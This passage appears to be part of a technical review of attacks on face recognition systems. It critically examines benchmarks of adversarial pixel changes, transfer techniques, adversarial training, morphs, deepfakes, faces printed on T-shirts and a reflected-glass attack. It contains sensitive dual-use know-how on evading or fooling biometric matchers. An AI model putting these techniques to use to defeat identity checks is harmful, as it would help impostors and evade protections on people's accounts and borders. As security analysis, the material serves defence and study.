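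The comparisons used to count false non-matches also differ from those at a real login. Fitzsimmons and Czajka compared frames from the same clip, so with interference on, both pictures had bars. At a real login, the template would come from a clean photo and only the new picture would have bars. The FNMR could then be higher or lower. Nobody stood in front of the camera, and a liveness check that recognises screens would have rejected all of the clips, including the clean ones. The researchers tested one phone model and only hypothesize that others with similar sensors would react the same way.

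These results show, at most, denial of recognition. A disturbance can stop a match by pushing the embedding far enough from the person's template in almost any direction. Impersonation requires moving the embedding towards one particular template, and the bars contain no information about which one. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.04, so an embedding that moves at random is very unlikely to end up near a chosen person's template.

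Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that some disturbed faces matched a different person in the set, and they put the rate at 96% for VGG-Face at an FMR of 5%. These matches could be with anyone in the set rather than a chosen target, and they are common even without an attack. If a face has an independent 5% chance of matching each of 49 strangers, it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁹) of matching at least one. The paper doesn't give this rate for the clean clips, so it's unclear how much the interference added.

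This undermines one of the paper's scenarios, in which an attacker tries to unlock somebody else's phone. A phone usually stores face templates for only one or two people, and the attacker's face would have to match one of them. Nothing in the experiment made a face more similar to a template that the attacker had chosen.

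## Two benchmarks that compared public models under attack

The studies of glasses, stickers and patches each attacked a few models under different conditions, so their success rates don't show which models are easier to fool. Two benchmarks ran the same attacks on several models. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared fifteen models, and *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared five. Both altered only digital images, even when the attack added a face mask or a pair of glasses.

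### Small pixel changes on fifteen models

FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace were the four public models in RobFR. They differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one resists an attack better than another. Yang and colleagues therefore trained eleven more. Six have different architectures but share CosFace's loss, which is similar to ArcFace's but subtracts the margin from cos θ instead of adding it to the angle. The other five were trained with different losses on the same 50-layer architecture.

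The main test used 6,000 pairs of photos from LFW. In half the pairs, both photos showed the same person. For dodging, the researchers altered one photo of a matching pair until the model rejected the pair. For impersonation, they altered one photo of a non-matching pair until the model accepted it. They aligned every face first because skipping that step causes errors of its own. Tests on video frames, on pairs of frontal and profile photos, and on a larger collection called MegaFace led to similar conclusions.

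They measured the size of a change in two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any pixel value, which is what ε limits in the basic adversarial problem. The ℓ2 size, as they scale it, is the root mean square of all the changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. In the white-box tests, they searched for the smallest change that worked on each pair and took the median. In the black-box tests, they altered pictures to fool each model in turn and tried them on the other fourteen, limiting the ℓ∞ size to 8 of the 255 brightness steps or the ℓ2 size to 4.

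The table gives the median smallest ℓ∞ change, in brightness steps, for a white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps.

| Model | Loss | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, public | Triplet | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| ArcFace, public | ArcFace | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | CosFace | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | CosFace | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50 | CosFace | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Shared 50-layer network | Ordinary classification | 1.66 | 1.41 |
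| Shared 50-layer network | AM-Softmax | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Shared 50-layer network | CosFace | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| Shared 50-layer network | ArcFace | 1.72 | 1.25 |

All fifteen models failed at a median change of less than two brightness steps, which is too small for anyone to notice. A buyer gains little from choosing the best one, but the differences between models help explain what makes a model easier to fool.

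On the shared network, replacing the ordinary classification loss with ArcFace's made dodging slightly harder but impersonation easier. These results support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the losses behind recent gains in accuracy don't substantially improve robustness. AM-Softmax and CosFace use the same formula, yet their models differ more in resistance to dodging than any other pair on the shared network. The gap could come from different margin sizes, which the formula doesn't fix, or from chance during training.

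Yang and colleagues also conclude that architecture matters more than the loss. The white-box results offer little support for this. The dodging results vary by 0.42 steps across the six architectures and 0.37 across the five losses, while the impersonation results vary more across losses (0.49) than architectures (0.28). ResNet50, by far the largest of the six networks, was the hardest to fool, but larger networks weren't always harder to fool than smaller ones. MobileFace, with 1.2 million weights, withstood larger changes than MobileNet, which has three times as many.

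The black-box tests are better evidence for the role of architecture. Small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easily fooled by pictures made on other models. Models from the same family tended to be fooled by pictures made on each other, as did models with similar margin losses. Pictures made on FaceNet transferred worst, but FaceNet differs from the others in both architecture and loss, so it's unclear which caused this.

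Impersonation required a smaller change than dodging on fourteen of the fifteen models, whereas the printed glasses would suggest the opposite. The match thresholds probably explain this. Yang and colleagues gave each model the threshold with the highest accuracy on LFW, which for the public ArcFace model corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.28. Strangers' embeddings are nearly at right angles, so an impersonator of that model's users only has to raise the similarity from about 0 to 0.28. A model that is 99.5% accurate makes 30 errors on 6,000 pairs, and if half of those are false matches, its FMR is 0.5%, five times the maximum that VeriLook allows.

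### Making an attack transfer

A plain gradient attack fits the surrogate model too closely. It exploits whatever raises the surrogate's score fastest, including quirks that no other model shares. Momentum reduces this problem by having each step follow a running total of the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₜ / ‖∇ₜ‖₁

Here ∇ₜ is the gradient at step t, and dividing it by ‖∇ₜ‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, puts all steps on the same scale. The number μ sets how much weight earlier steps get. If the scaled gradient for one pixel is 3, 2, −1 and 2 in four successive steps, a plain attack moves the pixel up, up, down and up. With μ = 1 the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so the pixel moves up every time. Momentum favours directions that hold over many steps, and changes in those directions are more likely to fool other models. It slightly weakens the attack on the model used to compute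 the gradients, and all fifteen RobFR models withstood slightly larger changes when the white-box attack used it.

Yang and colleagues added their own method, landmark-guided cutout. They had mapped which parts of a photo different face recognition models rely on, and found that the maps for the same photo differ considerably. If a surrogate relies mainly on the left eye, a plain attack mostly changes that area and may have little effect on a model that relies on the nose. Their method blanks out a few small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks before it computes each gradient. The surrogate then has to use the rest of the face, so the attack changes more of the regions that other models might use. The method transferred better than momentum alone, and better than blanking out random squares with the same total area.

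Combining several models into one surrogate often helps more than adding momentum. Tong and colleagues tested this with small pixel changes against a 50-layer ArcFace model whose training photos the attacker knew. With the best single surrogate, dodging succeeded on 35% of photos, or 55% with momentum. With four models combined, it succeeded on 86%, or 90% with momentum. For stickers on the face, neither technique made a meaningful difference.

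Yang and colleagues also used transfer to attack commercial services from Microsoft and Tencent without seeing their models. They made pictures using the four public models and submitted them to the services. Against Microsoft's service, dodging succeeded in 76.7% of attempts and impersonation in 65.0%. Tencent's service was more resistant. These rates again depend on thresholds that the researchers chose for accuracy on LFW, so they don't measure how often the attacks would succeed against a customer with stricter settings. Later researchers, including Huang et al. (2025) in *AdvFaceGAN*, have attacked services from Tencent, Aliyun and Face++.

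### What the attacker knows

FaceSec describes each attack by the kind of change and the attacker's knowledge, goal, and capability. The changes include faint ones across the whole picture and strong ones confined to eyeglass frames or to stickers on the cheeks and forehead. Another is a grid of colours on a face mask, kept coarse because cloth can't hold fine print. The goal is dodging or impersonation. Capability means whether the attacker has the time and money to make a new pattern for every photo or must use one pattern for several people.

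The attacker has one of four levels of knowledge about the target model: nothing, only its training photos, only its architecture, or both. An attacker who knows both can rebuild the model and run a white-box attack, and any other attacker has to use a surrogate. When the architecture was unknown, Tong and colleagues combined the other four models in the study to form the surrogate. When the training photos were unknown, they trained the surrogate on different photos of the same people.

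The main tests used models that pick a name from a fixed list of 100 people, much like the models in the first eyeglass study. Each person had one test photo, so each percentage point in this table of dodging results represents one photo.

| Target and attack | Knows nothing | Training photos | Architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, face mask | 26% | 32% | 63% | 100% |
| VGG-Face, faint pixel changes | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
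| FaceNet, stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| ArcFace with 50 layers, faint pixel changes | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| ArcFace with 101 layers, eyeglass frames | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |

When face masks are used to attack VGG-Face, an attacker who knows nothing about the model succeeds with 26 of the 100 photos. Knowing only the training photos raises this to 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing only the architecture raises it to 63, and knowing both raises it to 100. Any wrong answer counts as a success, so the counts include photos that the model would have got wrong with a plain mask.

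Most of the other results follow the same pattern, and Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture matters much more than knowing the training data. The 50-layer ArcFace model is an exception. Faint pixel changes worked better on it when the attacker didn't know the architecture. A likely reason is that the combined surrogate included the 18-layer and 101-layer versions of the same network.

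However, a surrogate with the target's architecture would also have started from the same weights, because Tong and colleagues built each fixed-list model by adding a final layer to a public model and training it further. Those shared weights may account for much of the attack's success.

A more informative test used two versions of FaceNet, which compare embeddings and were trained on different collections of photos. Faint pixel changes developed on one version achieved dodging on the other in 94% of attempts. The rate was only about 50% between ArcFace models that had different depths but the same training photos. This supports the conclusion about architecture, though the evidence includes only one pair of FaceNet models.

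The risk to a company that builds on a public model depends on how much of that model its product keeps. If the company runs the downloaded weights unchanged, an attacker who identifies them has full knowledge of the model. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, doubt that white-box attacks are realistic, partly because designers usually keep their parameters private, but this product's parameters are public. If the company trains the public weights further on its own customers' photos, its model is roughly comparable to the targets in the architecture column. Even if the company trains a well-known architecture from scratch, the FaceNet result suggests that keeping its training photos secret offers little protection against dodging.

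Impersonation is much harder than evasion. On the fixed lists, an attacker who knew nothing about the model succeeded with glasses, stickers or masks on at most 2 of the 100 photos. Knowing the architecture raised this to 21 to 28 photos for FaceNet, but to at most 5 for the other models. Against models that compare embeddings, these accessories mostly succeeded in less than 10% of attempts unless the attacker had the model itself. The tests also used digital pictures, so printing, lighting and the camera would lower the rates further. A product that shares a public model's architecture is therefore easier to evade than its owner might think, but FaceSec gives much less reason to worry about impersonation with printed glasses.

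### Is ArcFace harder to fool?

Tong and colleagues write that the "ArcFace architecture tends to be more robust than the others", while Yang and colleagues found no substantial benefit. They disagree partly because they use the name "ArcFace" differently. ArcFace is a loss, but the FaceSec models that carry the name also differ from VGG-Face and FaceNet in architecture and training photos, so the loss, the architecture or the photos could have made them more robust. RobFR compares losses on the same network, and there the effect of ArcFace is small and changes direction between dodging and impersonation.

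The attacks also differ, which explains most of the remaining difference between the benchmarks. When the attacker knew nothing about the model, dodging attacks with eyeglass frames succeeded on 3% to 9% of photos with the three ArcFace models, 13% with FaceNet and 23% with VGG-Face. Faint pixel changes, the only kind of attack that RobFR tested, succeeded on 81% to 87% with the ArcFace models, about the same as FaceNet's 83% and far above VGG-Face's 40%. FaceSec's results therefore agree with RobFR's on faint pixel changes, and the ArcFace models' advantage is limited to attacks that cover part of the face.

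The forehead patch that Kaznacheev and colleagues developed on an ArcFace model fits this pattern, since it misled FaceNet in more video frames than it misled the ArcFace model. But having the weights helps an attacker most against the models that otherwise resist accessories best. With full knowledge of the model, every kind of accessory fooled all three ArcFace models on at least 94% of photos, so any advantage these models have disappears when their weights are public.

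### Training on attacks and its cost

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked pictures with the correct names attached. In symbols, training looks for the weights w that minimize

Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + ηᵢ; w), yᵢ), with no pixel value in ηᵢ larger than ε

For each training photo xᵢ of person yᵢ, an attack finds the change ηᵢ that maximizes the loss L, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This repeats throughout training, and each attack takes several steps, so training takes several times as much computing as usual.

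Yang and colleagues trained models to resist changes of up to 8 brightness steps. The table compares some of them with an undefended model and with two defences that need less computation and alter the photo before it reaches the network. The last two columns again give the median smallest ℓ∞ change.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary classification loss | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
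| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary classification loss | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| Adversarial training, ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 |

Adversarial training forces the attacker to make changes about six or seven times as large, but it also makes the model less accurate for ordinary users. On 6,000 pairs, accuracy drops from 99.6% to 91.3%, which raises the number of errors from 24 to 522. Few operators would accept that many errors in everyday use to stop an attack they may never face.

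Random resizing roughly triples the change needed to fool the model and barely reduces accuracy. But the figure of 4.56 may overstate the protection, because an attacker who knows about the resizing can average the gradient over many randomly resized versions of the photo, as the makers of the hat stickers did over bends and tilts.

A trained defence also protects mainly against the changes it saw in training. When Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ2 size instead, adversarial training with the ordinary loss raised the median change needed for dodging only from 0.84 to 2.37. Tong and colleagues retrained their five models on faces partly covered by rectangles with adversarial patterns. VGG-Face then identified more than 70% of people correctly despite stickers or eyeglass frames, but face masks still fooled four of the five retrained models on more than 70% of photos. The exception was FaceNet,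 where retraining cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against frames and stickers.

### Newer models and defences

RobFR and FaceSec tested models from 2020 and earlier, so their rankings are mostly of historical interest. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) describe a newer contest, held as part of the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). Other teams entered systems without knowing which attacks the final test would include. Tremoço and colleagues tested these systems with gradient attacks they had developed on InsightFace's ArcFace model and with two simple image corruptions, a grid of black lines and damage to the most significant bits of the pixel values.

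The table shows attack success rates for three entries. The equal error rate in the first row is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal.

| Test | FaceNet with blurring | Image restoration first | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate on clean photos | 4.11% | 12.90% | 39.24% |
| Dodging, gradients from scaled copies | 14.00% | 20.81% | 41.30% |
| Dodging, noise in local patches | 40.63% | 27.57% | 41.15% |
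| Impersonation, gradients from scaled copies | 6.10% | 10.86% | 47.08% |
| Impersonation, noise in local patches | 19.84% | 13.87% | 46.82% |
| Dodging, grid of black lines | 71.09% | 73.15% | 53.83% |
| Dodging, damaged bits | 81.75% | 99.95% | 94.98% |

The adversarially trained model had a 39% error rate on clean photos, compared with 50% for guessing. The gradient attacks barely worsened its dodging results because its accuracy was already so low. This is an extreme case of the accuracy loss seen in RobFR, though it probably reflects one team's training more than adversarial training in general.

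The winning entry slightly blurred each photo before passing it to a FaceNet model. Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur with disrupting the attacks. They don't report results for the same model without it, and FaceNet has a different architecture, loss and training set from the ArcFace surrogate. In RobFR, differences like these made attacks transfer less well, so the blur may explain only part of the entry's success.

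The image corruptions did the most damage, but the attacker would have to submit a photo of a face covered in black lines, and an operator could reject it for poor quality. The results are also weak evidence about the strongest public models. The best entry had an equal error rate of 4.11% on good-quality photos resembling those in visa applications, and InsightFace's model was used only as the surrogate.

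In a separate part of the contest, entrants built software to detect attacked photos. The winning detector missed 0.19% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean photos, which would stop about 350 of every 10,000 honest users. Its makers had trained it to recognise each of the ten attacks in the training data, but it also detected new ones well. The contest didn't test whether an attacker who had the detector could find a picture that fools both it and the matcher.

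Newer architectures may resist attacks somewhat better. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude from their face-paint experiments that vision transformers are significantly more robust than convolutional networks, but the advantage of TransFace, a vision transformer, over the large InsightFace network disappeared when the paint was real.

Some of the latest work on defences addresses changes that people can see but wouldn't find suspicious. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make small edits to a face, such as ageing it slightly or turning the head a little, and searched for the edits that most reduced its similarity to the person's other photos. The search is about 9.5 times as fast as the strongest earlier attack of this kind, so it is practical to run during training. Adversarial training with these edits raised accuracy under attack by up to 28.6%,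 compared with at most 6.0% for existing defences. Against the earlier attack, which the models hadn't seen in training, the gain was up to 46.3%.

These are the best results from several settings, on test sets of 216 and 156 photo pairs, and they cover only dodging attacks. Shapira and colleagues also trained on clean photos to preserve ordinary accuracy. They found that the earlier attack added invisible pixel noise to its visible edits, and that JPEG compression removed much of the attack's effect. Cleaning up images with a diffusion model also worked against that attack, but made the models more vulnerable to the new one.

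## The 2023 audit of InsightFace with swapped, morphed and printed faces

The pixel changes in RobFR and FaceSec mean nothing to a person looking at the picture. An impostor can also submit a picture that visibly uses somebody else's face. Sadman and colleagues, at Queen's University in Canada, tested this on InsightFace by swapping faces between photos, blending two faces into one and imitating a printed photo. InsightFace declared a match in eight of nine comparisons. They count all eight as failures, but in several of them a match was the right answer.

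### Nine comparisons

The researchers tested r100-w2m, an InsightFace model trained on over 2 million photos of more than 50,000 people. They used the project's web demonstration, which compares two pictures and returns a similarity score and a sentence stating whether they show the same person. They left the match threshold at its default of 0.2.

The researchers took 15 photos of well-known people from the internet and made three test cases for each attack. They used an online service for the face swaps. For the morphs, they located the same landmarks on two faces, lined them up and laid one face over the other. They found no free software for imitating prints, so they wrote a filter that turns a photo grey, blurs it, inverts its colours and increases the contrast. They never printed a photo or held one in front of a camera.

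The table gives the similarity between each altered picture and an original photo. For swaps and morphs, the original shows the person labeled Subject 1 in the paper.

| Test case | Face swap | Morph | Simulated print |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3053 | 0.6421 | 0.3399 |
| B | 0.3268 | 0.6519 | 0.3049 |
| C | 0.3063 | 0.4536 | 0.0721 |

Only the last print scored below 0.2. Three cases per attack are too few to estimate an error rate, because an attack that works 37% of the time would still succeed in all three cases in about one of twenty such tests. Sadman and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and suggest repeating them on standard collections with more varied faces.

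The table of scores also lacks a baseline. It doesn't show how similar the two people in each swap or morph were beforehand, or what two ordinary photos of one of them would score. Without those numbers, it's hard to tell whether 0.31 is a high score for a face swap.

The count of eight depends heavily on the threshold. All three swaps and the two matching prints scored between 0.30 and 0.34, so a threshold of 0.35 would have rejected all five and accepted only the morphs. A bank has no reason to keep a demonstration page's default threshold. Yang and colleagues used 0.28 for the public ArcFace model in RobFR, and Komkov and Petiushko cited thresholds from 0.328 upwards for theirs, though these may not suit r100-w2m. The audit doesn't give the false match rate (FMR) at 0.2.

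### Whose face is in the picture?

The paper lists the same expected outcome for all nine comparisons, "They are NOT the same person". A system that checks whether pictures are genuine should reject all nine. But a matcher only determines whether two pictures show the same person's face, so the right answer depends on whose face is in the altered picture.

In the print tests, both pictures show the same person, so the matcher should accept them, and the two prints it accepted are correct matches. The paper describes case C as the one where InsightFace successfully identified the manipulated image. More likely, the filter degraded the face so badly that the matcher no longer recognised it, which would make case C a false non-match. The score of 0.07 is typical of two strangers, and nothing in the demonstration checks for manipulation.

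A morph contains part of the reference face, so it should score fairly high. Suppose the embeddings of two strangers are at right angles, and the embedding of their morph points exactly halfway between them. The morph is then at 45° to each person, and its cosine similarity to both is 0.71. More generally, if the two people have a similarity of c, the halfway embedding has a similarity of

√((1 + c)/2)

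to each of them. The embedding of a blended picture won't lie exactly halfway, but two of the audit's morphs, at 0.64 and 0.65, are close to this estimate. A threshold above 0.71 would reject most such morphs, though it would probably also reject many genuine photos taken in poor light or years apart.

Sadman and colleagues conclude from the high scores that morphs may be harder to defend against than swaps. That is probably true for a matcher working alone, but it follows from how a morph is made and would apply to any good matcher. A morph is dangerous in a passport because two people can match the same photo, but the researchers compared each morph only with Subject 1, so they did not test whether both people would match.

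The face swaps are the hardest to judge because the paper's description can be read in two ways. The researchers write that they "swap the face in 'Subject 1' with that in 'Subject 2'" and compare the result with Subject 1. On one reading, Subject 2's face replaced Subject 1's, leaving only Subject 1's hair, head shape and background, so a match with Subject 1 would be a false match. The paper's expected outcome fits this reading.

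It could also mean that Subject 1's face was put onto Subject 2's photo. The match would then be correct, and the low scores would show that the swap preserved the face poorly. The paper supports this reading, since it describes an attacker who puts the victim's features on the attacker's own picture. Comparing each swapped picture with Subject 2 as well would have settled the question. So at most the three swaps are clear errors by the matcher.

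### Deepfake videos against VGG-Face and FaceNet

Researchers at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, had run a much larger test of face swaps five years earlier. In *DeepFakes*, Korshunov and Marcel (2018) started with short videos of people reciting set phrases to a camera. They picked 16 pairs of people with similar features, such as moustaches or hairstyles, and used free software to swap the faces within each pair. They made ten deepfake videos for each of the 32 people, each in a low-resolution and a high-resolution version.

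They used two genuine videos to enroll each person in two public matchers, VGG-Face and Sandberg's re-implementation of FaceNet. They set each matcher's threshold at the equal error rate for genuine videos, then submitted the deepfakes.

| Matcher | Equal error rate, genuine videos | Low-resolution deepfakes accepted | High-resolution deepfakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 0.03% | 88.75% (284 of 320) | 85.62% (274 of 320) |
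| FaceNet | 0.00% | 94.38% (302 of 320) | 95.00% (304 of 320) |

The researchers don't state which of the two people they compared each deepfake with. Presumably it was the person whose face the software had inserted, because an impostor would use a deepfake that way. If so, the matchers recognised the face in the video correctly, and nothing checked whether the video was real.

The 320 videos are far stronger evidence than three swapped photos, but they cover only 32 people, and videos of the same person are similar. Attackers who already look like their targets also have an advantage. That likeness can't explain the whole result, because both matchers told the same people apart almost perfectly in genuine videos.

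FaceNet's threshold is less certain. The model's error rate was zero, so the scores of genuine users and impostors did not overlap, and any threshold in the gap between them would give the same error rate. But the number of accepted deepfakes could depend on where in that gap the threshold was.

Korshunov and Marcel tested several deepfake detectors because the matchers didn't reject deepfakes on their own. One detector looked for lip movements that didn't fit the speech, and its equal error rate on the low-resolution videos was 41.8%, not much better than guessing. The best one used 129 measures of image quality, such as blur and noise, and had an equal error rate of 3.33% on the low-resolution videos and 8.97% on the high-resolution ones. Higher resolution therefore made the deepfakes harder to detect but barely affected how often the matchers accepted them.

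An 8.97% error rate would turn away about 90 of every 1,000 honest users. The detector also had an advantage because it was trained on deepfakes made with the same software as those in the test, and face-swapping software has improved since. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Deep Morphing* (Korshunov and Marcel, 2019) reports the same experiment with the same acceptance rates, calling the videos "deep morphs", so it doesn't independently confirm the first paper.

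### Morphs at a stricter threshold

The closest large counterpart to the audit's morph tests also comes from Idiap. In *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?*, Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2022) used four methods to make about 7,000 morphs from two collections of portraits. FRLL has sharp, evenly lit photos of 102 people, and FERET is larger and older. One method combines dlib's 68 landmarks with the image software OpenCV, as the audit did. Two others use StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates realistic faces.

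They set each matcher's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.1% on ordinary photos. The table shows how often each matcher accepted a morph when comparing it with a genuine stored photo, as the audit did.

| Matcher | Landmark morphs, FRLL | Landmark morphs, FERET | StyleGAN2 morphs, FRLL | MIPGAN-II morphs, FRLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 72.0% | 40.6% | 11.0% | 62.7% |
| ArcFace | 73.8% | 35.2% | 18.3% | 46.5% |
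| VGG-Face | 48.6% | 21.0% | 9.1% | 30.4% |
| ISV, an older statistical method | 97.8% | 58.4% | 43.6% | 23.7% |

The landmark morphs still worked at a much more defensible threshold than the audit's, so the audit was right about the threat from morphs, though its evidence was thin. When Sarkar and colleagues stored the morph as the reference, as in a forged passport application, FaceNet accepted 83.3% of the comparisons on FRLL.

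Plain StyleGAN2 morphs look more convincing to people than landmark morphs but fooled the matchers much less often. A landmark morph still contains pixels from both faces, often with ghostly outlines around the head. StyleGAN2 instead converts each face to a list of numbers, averages the two lists and generates a new face from the result. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that matchers treat this face as a third person. MIPGAN-II adjusts the generated face until it resembles both originals, which raises the acceptance rates. The original MIPGAN-II paper reported rates about twice as high as Sarkar and colleagues found with their own version, possibly because its generator had been tuned on the photos used in its test.

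Sarkar and colleagues conclude that more accurate matchers are more vulnerable to morphs. This holds for FaceNet compared with VGG-Face, but ISV, the only matcher in the study without a neural network, accepted more landmark morphs than either. Sarkar and colleagues don't report how many genuine photos each matcher rejected at these thresholds. A matcher that rejects many genuine photos will also reject many morphs, which alone could make it look more secure.

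Morphs also fool commercial matchers. *Vulnerability of Face Morphing Attacks* (2023) compared an ArcFace matcher with Cognitec's commercial matcher on morphs of look-alikes and identical twins, and Cognitec's was more vulnerable to both. These pairs are an extreme case, since a matcher may confuse twins even without a morph.

The finding that generated morphs are weak may also be out of date. *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) found that they did "not yet pose a significant threat" to modern systems. *StableMorph* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) reports that morphs made with a newer kind of image generator have few visible flaws and still fool face recognition well.

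### Faces on paper and on T-shirts

Matchers recognize real prints more easily than they recognized images altered by the audit's filter. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) collects results from earlier tests in which researchers showed cameras printed or on-screen pictures of enrolled people. At an FMR of 0.1%, VGG-Face accepted 92.7% of these presentations and FaceNet accepted 99.8%. In another test, the commercial matcher VeriLook accepted all presentations at a stricter FMR of 0.01%. A threshold strict enough to keep strangers out therefore offers little protection against a good picture of an enrolled person.

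Printing can also help someone using a morph. Neddo, Blasingame and Liu (2024) found in *The Impact of Print-and-Scan in Heterogeneous Morph Evaluation Scenarios* that printing and scanning raised the chance of a false match by up to 5.64% for one type of morph. The process can also hide traces of blending that a detector might otherwise find.

Ibsen and colleagues, at Hochschule Darmstadt in Germany and Idiap, then tested faces printed on T-shirts. Border authorities had already identified such shirts as a possible means of attack, partly because a traveller can hide one under a jacket until reaching the gate. The researchers generated 100 faces of people who don't exist and printed each on a white T-shirt. Eight people wore the shirts in eight poses, with at least two wearers per shirt, producing 1,608 attack pictures.

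Unlike a face printed on a sheet of paper, one printed on a T-shirt usually appears in the picture with the wearer's own face, which is a problem for the attacker. The researchers therefore first tested three public face detectors: dlib's, MTCNN and RetinaFace.

| Pose | Wearer's face found: dlib | MTCNN | RetinaFace | T-shirt face found, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
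| Wearing a face mask | 92.04% | 100% | 100% | 99.83% |
| Looking down | 88.56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hands over the face | 0.50% | 10.45% | 11.94% | 99.17% |

All three detectors nearly always found the printed face. Wearers could reliably hide their own faces from the detectors only by covering them with both hands. A face mask made no difference to MTCNN and RetinaFace, so a system that halts when it finds two faces would have blocked most of these attacks without liveness detection. Some systems, such as the login procedure that Zhou and colleagues describe, take the largest face. They might pick the printed face even with the wearer's face in full view, since the prints covered most of the shirt.

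The researchers cropped out the T-shirt faces and ran them through ArcFace and a commercial matcher, both set to a false match rate of 0.1%. When the stored photo was the same picture printed on the shirt, ArcFace accepted 98.9% of the faces and the commercial matcher accepted 99.6%. The rates fell to 92.7% and 96.7% when the stored photo was a computer-generated variation of that picture, showing the same person with changes in age, smile, lighting and head position. Real photos taken on different days would probably match less often.

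These rates assume that the system has already chosen the printed face, so they don't measure the success rate of the whole attack. With hands over the face, RetinaFace missed the wearer in about 88% of pictures. If 92.7% of those pictures went on to match, the attack would succeed roughly 82% of the time against a system that uses RetinaFace and ArcFace and stops whenever it finds two faces. Against the same system, the attack would always fail in the other poses in the table, where RetinaFace always found the wearer. Staff at a border gate would probably notice an attacker standing with both hands over their face, but there may be nobody watching an unattended door.

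Existing liveness detectors performed poorly on the shirts. Two detectors trained on other attacks had equal error rates of about 24% to 26%. The best method in the study, which combined depth measurements with a search for unusual images, had a rate of 12.5%. When set to miss 5% of the T-shirts, it rejected 18.5% of real faces.

All of these methods looked only at the cropped face. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) used the whole picture. One program finds the person and another finds the faces, and the system reports an attack if the lowest face is too far below the top of the person. This rule separated all the T-shirt pictures from 152 pictures of real faces.

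The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers chose the best cut-off using the same pictures they tested it on. The rule also assumes that only one person is in view, and it would miss a wearer who pulled the shirt up in front of their own face. But it uses the position of the body, which the matcher never receives. The network receives only a small aligned square containing the face, so even a perfect matcher couldn't tell that the face came from someone's chest.

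### Newer matchers and detectors together

In 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, tested matchers, liveness detectors and morph detectors on the same pictures. They used a theatre trick from the nineteenth century, Pepper's ghost, in which a pane of glass reflects a second image over the scene behind it. The camera records roughly

(1 − R) · attacker's face + R · reflected face

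where R is the share of light that the glass reflects. The result is a morph made by light before it reaches the camera, so the attacker doesn't need to inject a file.

The researchers filmed pictures of 100 people with the reflection at strengths from zero to full, and took 8,482 frames from the videos. The table shows the results at a false match rate (FMR) of 1%.

| Matcher | Matched the reflected person | Matched a third person | False non-match rate (FNMR), no reflection |
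|---|---|---|---|
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 3.70% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.46% | 0% |
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 14.81% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka call ArcFace the most vulnerable model, with 32.75% of frames accepted at a false match rate of 5%. Most of those matches were with people who appeared neither behind the glass nor in the reflection, so they wouldn't help an impostor enter a particular account. For impersonating a chosen person, buffalo_l was the most vulnerable at both thresholds, though it accepted fewer than one frame in ten. At least one frame succeeded in 27 of the 100 videos, which matters if a login keeps checking frames until it finds a match.

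MagFace accepted almost none of the attacks, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka attribute to how it handles image quality. But it also rejected about one in seven genuine comparisons, a rate that would frustrate users.

The liveness results are harder to interpret because no living person took part. Both the attacker's face and the clean comparison pictures came from a laptop screen, which a liveness detector should reject. The three detectors in the study passed about 90% to 95% of the clean pictures as live. They passed 80% to 95% of the pictures with a full-strength reflection, and two of the three passed fewer of these than of the clean ones. These figures mainly show that the detectors were poor at spotting a laptop screen, and they give little evidence of how a good detector would handle a real person behind glass.

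The morph detectors offer a better comparison, because the researchers also tested them on ordinary digital morphs. With false alarms limited to 3%, two of the four detectors caught every digital morph but missed 20% and 51% of the reflected ones. The third missed 40% of the digital morphs and 16% of the reflected ones, and the fourth missed all of the digital morphs and 61% of the reflected ones. The first two therefore had trouble with a kind of morph they hadn't seen in training, much as the liveness detectors had with T-shirts.

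### Who has to add the check

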